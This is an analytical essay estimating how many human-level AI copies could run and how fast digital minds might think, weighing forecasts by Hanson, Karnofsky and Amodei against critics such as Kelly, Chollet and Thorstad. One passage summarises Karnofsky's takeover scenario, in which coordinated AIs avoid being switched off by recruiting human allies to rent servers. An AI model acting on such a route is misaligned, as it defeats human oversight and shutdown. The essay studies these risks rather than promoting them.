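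Hanson still expected drastic change, because of what copying would do to the labor market. In his example, an uploaded contract lawyer would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to repay the loan for its own computer and still find life worth living. Even if only a few uploads reasoned this way, they would keep making copies until the wages of contract lawyers fell to about the lowest that any of them would accept. Hanson thought that a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. That person would presumably be excellent at the job, since few people would pay to copy an average lawyer instead. Copying could therefore greatly raise the average quality of work without producing anyone better than the best human.

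Hanson also expected uploads to run many times faster than people. He assumed a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second, and he imagined running it on the tiny mechanical computers Drexler had proposed. An upload could then have a body 7 millimeters tall, use 16 watts of power, and think and move about 260 times faster than a person. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts to do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so Hanson's uploads would need hardware thousands of times more efficient than that.

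He also saw limits. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, and at first the fast minds would have to learn from ordinary humans managing processes that run at human pace, so very fast hardware might not be worth its cost. A large family of copies might do badly at creative work because they would all think alike. Nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane, or keep learning, after a thousand years of experience.

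Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed the idea in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), which draws on Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*. Karnofsky thought digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than biological ones, and that teams of them could speed up or slow down so that every part of a project finished on time. He conceded in the companion *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes that neuroscience is nowhere near making digital people possible, although he guessed that existing computers might be powerful enough. He also hoped that thinking about digital people would help readers see how productive advanced AI could be.

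A year later Karnofsky applied the argument directly to AI in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), which assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. He thought numbers alone would be dangerous, whereas most earlier writers had worried about a superintelligence that could invent new weapons or manipulate anyone. If a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilization over the internet, we ought to worry, and he thought we should worry about a similar population of AIs for the same reason. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a later interview, also discusses this prospect of an AI "population explosion".

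Karnofsky set aside why AIs would attack anyone, supposed that they would coordinate against humans, and asked who would win. He answered the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that a large population of AIs would probably find servers that people couldn't switch off, for example by recruiting human allies to rent them. He also considered the objection that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check, and replied that this doesn't help if the AIs all take the same side. That is true, but it shows how much his argument depends on assuming coordination. If AIs from different companies would not cooperate, we can infer little from their total number about who would win.

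The best-known version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a model that can work on its own for days or weeks and control laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of instances on the hardware used to train it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow them down. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

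The earlier argument relied on speed and the number of copies, and Amodei adds somewhat better thinking. Each instance he describes is above ordinary human level because it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. An instance might be only slightly better than the best human in each field, but no human is the best in every field.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), repeated this definition and imagined a larger and more capable country of 50 million, all "much more capable" than any Nobel winner, statesman or technologist. He now wrote that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but he gave the country only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Fifty million minds with that tenfold advantage would do 500 million person-years of thinking in a year, while at 200 times human speed they would do 10 billion. In 2024 he thought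 such AI could arrive as early as 2026, and by January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one to two years away, or much further.

Genewein and colleagues base the argument on human-level systems rather than geniuses. They imagine millions or billions of these systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, and think it "seems hard to argue" that this would not be superintelligence. Their main doubt is whether computing power, and the money and resources behind it, can keep growing for long enough.

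### The arithmetic of copies

All of these authors need to know how many copies somebody could run. Computer scientists measure the work involved in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the rate of work in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. To find how many years of work a given amount of computing buys, we divide it by what one instance uses in a year:

instance-years = total FLOP / (FLOP/s for one instance × seconds in a year)

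Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. He assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so whoever trained it could spend the same amount of computing again on

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million instance-years

This would be over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky considered it only a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and could also find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

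The number is so large because training a model takes far more computing than running it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) describes an image classifier that took about a billion times more computing to train than it uses to label one picture. In Karnofsky's example, training takes as much computing as running one instance for 10¹⁶ seconds. Someone who expects a human-level AI to need little computing to train but a lot to run should expect far fewer copies on its first day.

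An instance-year is an amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 320 million instances at once. If it took three months, the machines must have been four times as powerful, and they could run nearly 1.3 billion.

Developers could also run fewer copies at higher speed, as far as the hardware allows. An instance that thinks 100 times faster uses about 100 times as many operations per second, so the computing power that runs 320 million instances at human speed would run 3.2 million at 100 times human speed. That is close to the top of Amodei's original range. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, which would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. The forecast describes those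 copies as superintelligent, so its numbers can't be used as estimates for Karnofsky's human-level workers.

Comparisons with human workforces leave out working hours. An instance that never stops works about 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. In hours, 320 million instance-years equal about 1.4 billion years of full-time human work.

But a company would not use all its computing power to run copies of AI researchers, because the copies would need some of it for their experiments. In the AI 2027 forecast, the million fast copies use only 6% of the company's computing power, while 35% goes to their experiments and 20% to generating training data.

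Even a small fraction could matter a lot in some fields. According to *Counting AGIs*, thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. Several thousand good AI researchers would therefore be a large addition to the field, and 320 million would be far more than it has ever had. The essay also lists reasons why AI might not keep improving itself, such as an unexpected plateau around human level.

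The number of copies would also grow quickly if present trends continued. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power grew tenfold each year, it would grow 10 billion times in a decade. Someone who can run one instance today could then run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people. They don't assume this will happen. If investment stopped growing, they estimate that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given job by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, an AI job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

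### How much computing power a human mind needs

The weakest input is the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one instance. Since no AI yet does everything a person can, most estimates start from the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

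He relied mainly on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what they do. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, each pass on one signal per second, and that modeling each signal takes 10 operations. The total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Different assumptions about signal rates, or about how much detail matters, can easily raise or lower the total by a factor of a hundred.

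Carlsmith gave less weight to a method that starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up. He also considered an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which physicists call Landauer's limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts or so would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more operations than that. (A fourth method, based on how much information moves around the brain, he mentioned mostly to encourage others to work on it.)

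These estimates concern how much computing would be enough with the right software, which Carlsmith stresses may be very hard to create. A computer also needs enough memory, and has to move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. But the brain may not do a task in the most efficient way, so a well-designed AI might need less computing than estimated.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) shows how much depends on this choice. Shiller uses "digital mind" more narrowly than most writers, for AI systems with several traits that might lead people to care about their welfare, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and an ability to learn. He estimates how many the world could run by forecasting the total computing power of AI chips, assuming that some share goes to digital minds, and dividing that share by a benchmark for one mind.

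Shiller's benchmarks include the whole human brain, the part of it that does the thinking, and two of Meta's language models, Llama-3 405B and Llama-2 7B. For the models, he counts one second of thought as 100 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word), with two operations per weight for each token. By that formula, Llama-3 405B needs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, though his table gives ten times as much.

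The table below applies his benchmarks and the ends of Carlsmith's plausible range to Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP and to 0.1% of the chips in Shiller's moderate forecast for 2030.

| What one mind needs | FLOP/s | Instance-years from 10³⁰ FLOP | Minds running at once in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 320,000 | 6,200 |
| Whole human brain | 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 620,000 |
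| Thinking part of the brain | 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 6.2 million |
| Llama-3 405B | 8 × 10¹³ | 390 million | 7.6 million |
| Bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 62 million |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10¹² | 23 billion | 440 million |

Changing the benchmark from a human brain to Llama-2 7B multiplies the estimated number of digital minds by about 700. For 2030, this choice matters much more than the forecast of chip production, because Shiller's most optimistic scenario has only about 14 times as much computing power as his most conservative one. By 2050, the optimistic scenario has about 30,000 times as much, so the forecast matters more than the benchmark. The share of computing that goes to digital minds is at least as hard to guess, and he considers values from 0.001% to 10%.

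He also estimated demand separately, by adding up how many virtual friends, assistants, tutors, robot pets and so on people might want. His median estimates are about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050, but his high estimate for 2050 is 91 billion. He concludes that computing power probably won't be the main limit, because people may not want more minds than the hardware can run. Hanson's lawyers faced a similar limit, since nobody would pay for another copy once wages no longer covered its costs.

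None of Shiller's totals measures the size of an AI workforce. Many of his digital minds are companions that would be active for a few hours a week, while a tireless AI researcher with no personality might not count as a digital mind at all. Llama-2 7B is also a poor benchmark for work, because it is weak by 2026 standards and a billion copies of it could not do the work of a billion lawyers.

The most useful benchmark for how much computing a digital worker needs would be an AI that can do the job. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used this approach in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* and estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers on the tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and one H100 does roughly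 as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. That hardware could therefore run only about 1.7 million workers if each needs as much computing as a brain, and at least ten times as many if each needs only what a current model uses. The larger estimate covers a narrow set of tasks, and an AI that could do all of a person's work might well need more computing than the models that do part of it.

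### Matching 30,000 experts

We can apply the same arithmetic to Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which requires a system to do more in one year than tens of thousands of experts could do in ten. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because the experts could otherwise always match the system by building a superintelligence and having it solve the problem.

Suppose there are 30,000 experts. In ten years they do 300,000 expert-years of work, and the AI system has one year to match them. It could do so with 10,000 instances running at 30 times human speed:

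10,000 instances × 30 × 1 year = 300,000 expert-years

At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each instance at human speed, this takes a little under 10²⁷ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing that Karnofsky assumed for training. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it takes about a hundredth. Anyone who trains a human-level AI with as much computing as Karnofsky assumed will have far more than they need to match 30,000 experts on paper.

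The weak points are two unstated assumptions behind the multiplication: that each instance works as well as an expert, and that no work is lost in dividing the job among the instances.

This view assumes that the AI's work would be as good as that of the experts it has to beat. That is a large assumption, because Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI at about the median person's ability on most cognitive tasks. Ten thousand fast copies of a median person would not immediately make a good physics department. At 30 times human speed, they could complete a ten-year education in four months, but not everyone who studies physics for ten years becomes an expert. A developer with spare computing power could instead run each task a hundred times and keep the best result. That would help in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but much less in fields where recognizing the best answer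 is nearly as hard as finding it.

How much is lost by dividing the work depends on how the system reaches 300,000 expert-years. The human experts lose time to meetings, misunderstandings and duplicated work, and the standard already includes those losses. If 30,000 instances ran at ten times human speed, they could divide the job as the humans did and lose no more than the humans did. A system of 300,000 instances at human speed would have to divide the job ten times more finely, and it may not have that many separate pieces. Multiplying speed by the number of instances gives the same total for both systems, but the fast one is much more likely to succeed.

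Amdahl's law applies here too. If the experts spent a tenth of their ten years on waits that nobody can shorten, those waits alone would use up the AI system's whole year.

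## The view that hardware ratios say little about capability

Multiplying speed by the number of instances gives a meaningful total only if thinking adds up like hours of labor, and several well-known critics think it doesn't. They accept that a chip switches millions of times faster than a neuron fires, but they don't think we can infer much from this about what a mind running on the chip could do.

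### Kelly's case against a ladder of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Nobody has a measurement that could rank a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is bad at most of what humans are good at. Kelly thinks that every mind is a bundle of separate abilities, and that the human bundle is one peculiar combination among a vast number of possible ones.

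On this view, no single scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein and beyond. A machine could far exceed us at some kinds of thinking and still not be "above" us. Kelly also expects trade-offs. Engineers can't optimize everything at once, so he thinks a mind built to do everything would do worse than specialists at each task.

He also asks why people assume that the limit of intelligence is far above us, since every physical quantity he can think of is finite. But a finite limit can still be a long way off. The speed of light, for example, is more than a million times the speed of an airliner.

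### Can anyone measure general intelligence?

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, gave the objection a mathematical form in a 2017 essay. He argued that general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay and answers it point by point.

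Yudkowsky answers with an example about coins. Suppose a coin may be biased, and you have no idea which way. After M heads and N tails, an old rule due to Laplace gives

probability of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of tails at 1 in 6 after four heads and no tails, and the chance of heads at about 2 in 3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who always predicts a 73% chance of heads will do slightly better than the rule if the coin has that bias, but badly with most other coins. The rule works for any fixed bias, but it cannot detect a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. So the person's method is more general than Laplace's, which is more general than the fixed guess.

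The theorem is still true. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, no method would beat a blind guess. But in such a world, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would be as likely to land tails next as heads. Our world has patterns, and some minds can find more kinds of pattern than others.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a score for any agent, and Genewein and colleagues, who include them both, use it to ground their talk of superintelligence. The Legg-Hutter score is an average over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones:

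score of agent π = sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in task μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It works as follows:

1. It treats every computable world as a possible description of the one it is in, and gives simpler worlds more weight.
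2. After each observation, it adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, so worlds that predicted the observation well gain and the others lose.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the future, averaged across all these worlds.

AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its future reward. An agent specialized for one world can outperform AIXI there, but no agent does better on average across the worlds AIXI considers. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many of these worlds and no program can determine in general which of them will ever produce a prediction.

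The score defines general intelligence as a single quantity without contradiction, which answers the claim that the idea is incoherent. But Kelly could reasonably reply that the score has little to do with our world. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a human or a squirrel, and most computable tasks interest no one.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the tasks. Translating between two languages requires an interpreter of some fixed length. If that length is 100 bits, a task's weight could change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Theorists often ignore this factor because the interpreter doesn't get longer as tasks get more complex, but a factor that large could easily change how a human ranks against a squirrel.

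Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the complaint about relevance and say they don't use the score literally. They suggest the score could count only tasks of current or future human interest, though applying that restriction strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Someone would also have to choose the tasks, and Kelly's objection would apply to that choice.

### Surpassing people without a single scale

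We can show that one mind surpasses another without a single scale. A system that is at least as good as people at every task and better at some is ahead no matter how we weight the tasks. Genewein and colleagues come close to this standard when they require a superintelligence to beat large groups of experts at virtually all tasks.

Kelly doubts that any one system will manage this. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do with their body. This precedent is fair but weaker for software, because a computer can switch programs in an instant, while a crane can't turn into a racing car. A system could contain a thousand specialist programs and send each problem to the right one, and its users would see a single very capable mind.

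A system may not need to outperform humans at everything. The abilities that matter are those that bring control over everything else, such as skill in science, engineering and planning. Humans decide whether a forest is cut down, even though squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns.

### How much intelligence lies outside the brain

Chollet argues mainly that a brain is only one part of what makes a person intelligent. MIRI's reply quotes his example of a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, which might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Chollet concludes that human intelligence lies mostly in our civilization, including its books, tools and science.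 On this view, improving only the brain would do little to increase intelligence, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory would do little to increase the output of the whole line.

He also argues that if brainpower were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would have solved the great open problems or taken over the world, and they haven't.

Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little for this to show much. Nobody has ever had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster. Sexual reproduction also prevents anyone from being born with a complex new mental ability. If the ability needed ten genes and each gene were present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to favor them. He adds that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't.

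He also uses the game of Go. No human could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the best players, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. This refutes the general claim that the best human marks the limit of what a mind can do. But a Go program is given all the rules and can always determine who has won, which isn't true of most of science. The culture Chollet has in mind may be much harder to replace than a few thousand years of accumulated knowledge about Go.

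Language models further complicate Chollet's argument. They have no human body or childhood, but they have learned a great deal of human culture from text. This supports his view that much of our intelligence is in the record we leave behind, but it also suggests that a machine can learn much of that record without a human upbringing.

Chollet said that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He supposes that progress might be only 50 times faster, so even by his own figures, 95% of the speed advantage would be lost. By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain would require thinking to take up about 98% of the work. That share seems high for a field that spends so much time waiting for computers, though Yudkowsky expects the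 researchers to choose smaller experiments.

### When a narrow channel helps

Lawrence argues that slow speech, which seems like a handicap, made people more capable by forcing them to think in abstractions. According to Genewein and colleagues, he compares minds by their "embodiment factor", which is a mind's internal processing power divided by the rate at which it can take in and send out information. This factor is high for humans and low for machines.

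We can roughly estimate the gap for speech. Someone talking at 150 words a minute produces about three tokens a second. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per token. Llama-3 405B uses about 8 × 10¹¹, a few hundred times fewer.

But engineers can change this ratio. If a model writes several hundred tokens of private reasoning for every token of its answer, it does about as much work per answer token as the human speaker. Training also pushes models to find general patterns. Genewein and colleagues describe training as a kind of compression, since a model has to predict enormous amounts of text with a limited number of weights. So a digital mind could have fast channels for data and narrow ones wherever a bottleneck helps it think.

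### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He has some sympathy for people who doubt that the concept of general intelligence makes sense, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it does.

Thorstad shows how extreme the required growth is. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a famous 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well but predicted that the population, now a little over 8 billion, would be infinite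 by 2026.

Thorstad expects growth to slow because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where you catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves.

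Whether this prevents an explosion depends on two rates. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, but the next generation takes k times as much research to build. If the first step takes time T, then

time for step n = T × (k/2)^(n − 1)

With k = 3, each step takes 1.5 times as long as the last, so progress slows down, but with k = 1.5, each step takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many steps would fit into 4T. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to apply, though a great deal could change before it did.

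One of Thorstad's own examples has a low k. From 1971 to 2014, the semiconductor industry doubled hardware capacity every two years, in line with Moore's law, while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. That is about 21 doublings, each of which took roughly 14% more research than the last, so k was about 1.14. The pace stayed steady because chips weren't doing the research. If every doubling had also doubled the speed of research, progress would have accelerated enormously. The record for drugs is far worse, and nobody knows which field AI research will resemble.

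Doubling an AI's ability might also fall well short of doubling the speed of research, because other parts of the process can slow it down. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that the sustained growth in Bostrom's model is a strong assumption, and that growth in natural systems usually levels off.

However, slow growth wouldn't rule out superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Hanson's and Karnofsky's arguments require only one mind of human ability and enough hardware to run many fast copies of it, so they would still stand even if Thorstad is right about everything else.

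### Power and tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that a more capable AI system automatically has more power, though they don't predict that AI will stop improving. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay on Substack, places this disagreement at the center of their dispute with people who fear superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, in the companies, laws and institutions that determine how people use it. An AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design.

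They also think that comparing a computer with a brain leaves out the tools to which humans owe their abilities, which now include AI. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of technology. If this is right, better AI raises the standard that AI has to beat, because people can use it too.

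On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Chess rewards enormous amounts of computation, but they think experts with simple tools can already forecast nearly as accurately as the data allow.

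The blogger Scott Alexander replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think we are anywhere near the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never claimed someone from the savanna could predict elections. Alexander's argument shows that the unaided brain is unlikely to be optimal, but their claim is about people with polls, statistics and training. Only forecasting contests can show how close such people come to the limit of accuracy.

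AI systems can use the same tools as people, often much faster. A fairer test might compare an AI working alone with the same AI working alongside people. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as the point where a large group of humans adds practically nothing to what the AI can do alone. They rejected this definition because it might be a much higher standard than their own, and because readers might forget that people would still have to decide what was worth producing. But this definition would keep the standard from rising every time people got better tools.

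The argument about power is partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI are outside the system "and should be", and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. External limits restrict what an AI can do while people maintain them, but they aren't evidence of what it could do if people gave it laboratories, money and authority.

### How the critics' predictions have held up

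Some of these claims are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

| Claim | What has happened |
|---|---|
| AIs will be specialized, and none will be general-purpose (Kelly) | Mostly overtaken: one language model can now write programs, do mathematics and hold a conversation |
| There is no evidence that AI performance is growing exponentially (Kelly) | Mostly overtaken: results on many tests have accelerated |
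| Very human-like thought needs something like living tissue (Kelly) | Partly overtaken: models on ordinary chips reason with human ideas, at least to some degree |
| No single system will do everything better than people (Kelly) | Still true |
| Our environment, not our brains, is the bottleneck (Chollet, quoted by MIRI) | Overtaken in mathematics |
| No AI will be able to develop an AI better than itself (Chollet, quoted by MIRI) | Undecided: models do part of the work under human supervision |
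| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting or harmful persuasion (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Disputed |

Mathematics is the clearest case against Chollet. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids pushed by an outside force, can break down in finite time. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speedups, written in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Neither problem needed a new laboratory or a better environment, so a lack of thinking held them up. Chollet could fairly reply that the models learned mathematics from centuries of human work.

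Kelly's claim about exponential growth is harder to judge because, as he said, nobody has a unit for "twice as smart". In 2017 he found no evidence of such growth. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that improvement on many tests has sped up, and infer that AI abilities recently grew faster than linearly over time.

The two predictions about forecasting and persuasion are still in dispute. Tournaments can settle the one about forecasting, but persuasion is harder to test. Even if an AI were far more persuasive than any human on most subjects, that wouldn't show it could talk people into harming their own interests, and researchers can't ethically test that directly.

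Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that there would be few real-world tasks in which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. That now looks too cautious. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found nearly a thousand security flaws of a single type in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them.

In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and their colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

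Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such breakthroughs count against their view, because their view is about how people adopt AI. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this wouldn't show that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that one development, AI that improves itself, would make them more likely to be wrong. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. A year later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development, still under human supervision.

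## How much faster could a digital mind think?

Applying Amdahl's law to a digital mind requires a figure for how much faster it thinks. Amodei used 10 to 100 for his geniuses, Hanson got 260 for his uploads, and Bostrom's examples go up to a million. Each of these figures requires an estimate of serial speed, which is the number of steps a system can take per second when each step depends on the one before. Serial speed is different from parallel capacity, the amount of independent work a system can do at once. A thousand clerks can add up a thousand columns of numbers at once, but they will finish a single calculation no sooner than one clerk would if each line needs the result of the line above.

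### From switching speed to thinking speed

A processor cycles ten million times faster than a neuron fires, but it does much less in each cycle. In one cycle it might add two numbers, while a neuron combines signals from roughly a thousand others before it fires.

Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, allows for this difference. They assume a billion switches a second for a transistor, 100 spikes a second for a fast neuron, and a thousand switches in a row for each spike:

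speed-up = 1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

The figure of 1,000 comes from a deliberately pessimistic scenario in which hundreds of transistors record a spike's strength and have to update the record 1,000 times in sequence, because other signals keep altering the spike as it travels. Even then, the transistors could complete the whole sequence 10,000 times in the time a neuron takes to fire once.

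The calculation counts only steps in series. Critics sometimes object that a neuron does far more computing than a thousand transistor switches could. They may well be right, but if transistors do the extra work side by side, the machine needs more of them and no more time. The argument does depend on some other assumptions:

- Somebody knows which operations in the brain matter and has built circuits that perform them.
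- Every neuron has its own circuits, so none of them has to wait for a turn.
- A thousand switches in a row are enough to capture the effect of a spike.
- Signals between circuits arrive quickly enough not to delay the next step.

It also leaves out the work of deciding whether to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, and say they would be surprised if the decision needed well over a thousand switches in series. If it needed another thousand, the speed-up would be 5,000 times. If the whole process took 100,000 switches in series, the speed-up would be 100 times, and the machine would slow to human speed only at 10 million. So the estimate of a thousand switches could be far too low and a digital mind would still be much faster than a person.

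The assumption that every neuron has its own circuits is more doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their argument needs only hardware that existed in 2025. The transistors did exist, but nobody had arranged them into a machine that gives each neuron its own circuits. The chips that run AI models instead have a limited number of arithmetic circuits, which all the parts of a model take turns using.

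Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) follows what happens inside one of these chips, Nvidia's A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next one takes 200 to 350. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. The chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any such multiplication, which is over 6,000 ticks, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to keep its circuits busy. A large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to wait for earlier results:

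200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That allows 50 tokens per second, or about 28 million clock cycles per token. Erdil concludes that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that we should compare the total number of operations instead. Total operations are the right measure of how much work a system can do, but they don't measure how long a chain of reasoning takes when each step depends on the last, so we still need a measure of serial speed.

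A chip engineer replied in the comments that dedicated hardware could have a separate multiplier for every connection in the model. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion connections, so hardware built for it would need as many multipliers as 310,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The engineer calculated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Erdil answered that a machine with 10¹⁵ connections would cover nearly two square kilometers. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so the machine could not take more than about 300,000 steps a second. The same tradeoff between size and speed limited Bostrom's dwarf planet. But the engineer put the brain's rate at about 1,000 steps a second, so even Erdil's limit would allow a machine 300 times as fast as a brain.

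### Why slowness saves energy

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that brains are slow because slowness saves energy. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and send signals at up to 100 meters per second, both around a million times slower than in a computer. In both brains and computers, the fastest signals travel about 10 centimeters in one step. Cannell calculates that ordinary digital circuits running at the brain's very low voltage could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons, so low voltage alone doesn't explain why neurons are so slow.

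He thinks the brain already uses close to the least energy it can for each operation. If so, its power use can only rise in proportion to its speed:

power = energy per operation × operations per second

He estimates that a machine built like a brain would use about 10 watts at brain speed. The table adds the cost of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the heat each square meter would give off if the machine had a brain's surface area.

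| Speed | Power | Electricity for a year | Heat per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain speed | 10 W | $9 | 1,000 W, like strong sunlight |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 kW | $8,800 | 1 million W, like a modern AI chip |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 10 MW | $8.8 million | 1 billion W, hotter than the surface of the Sun |

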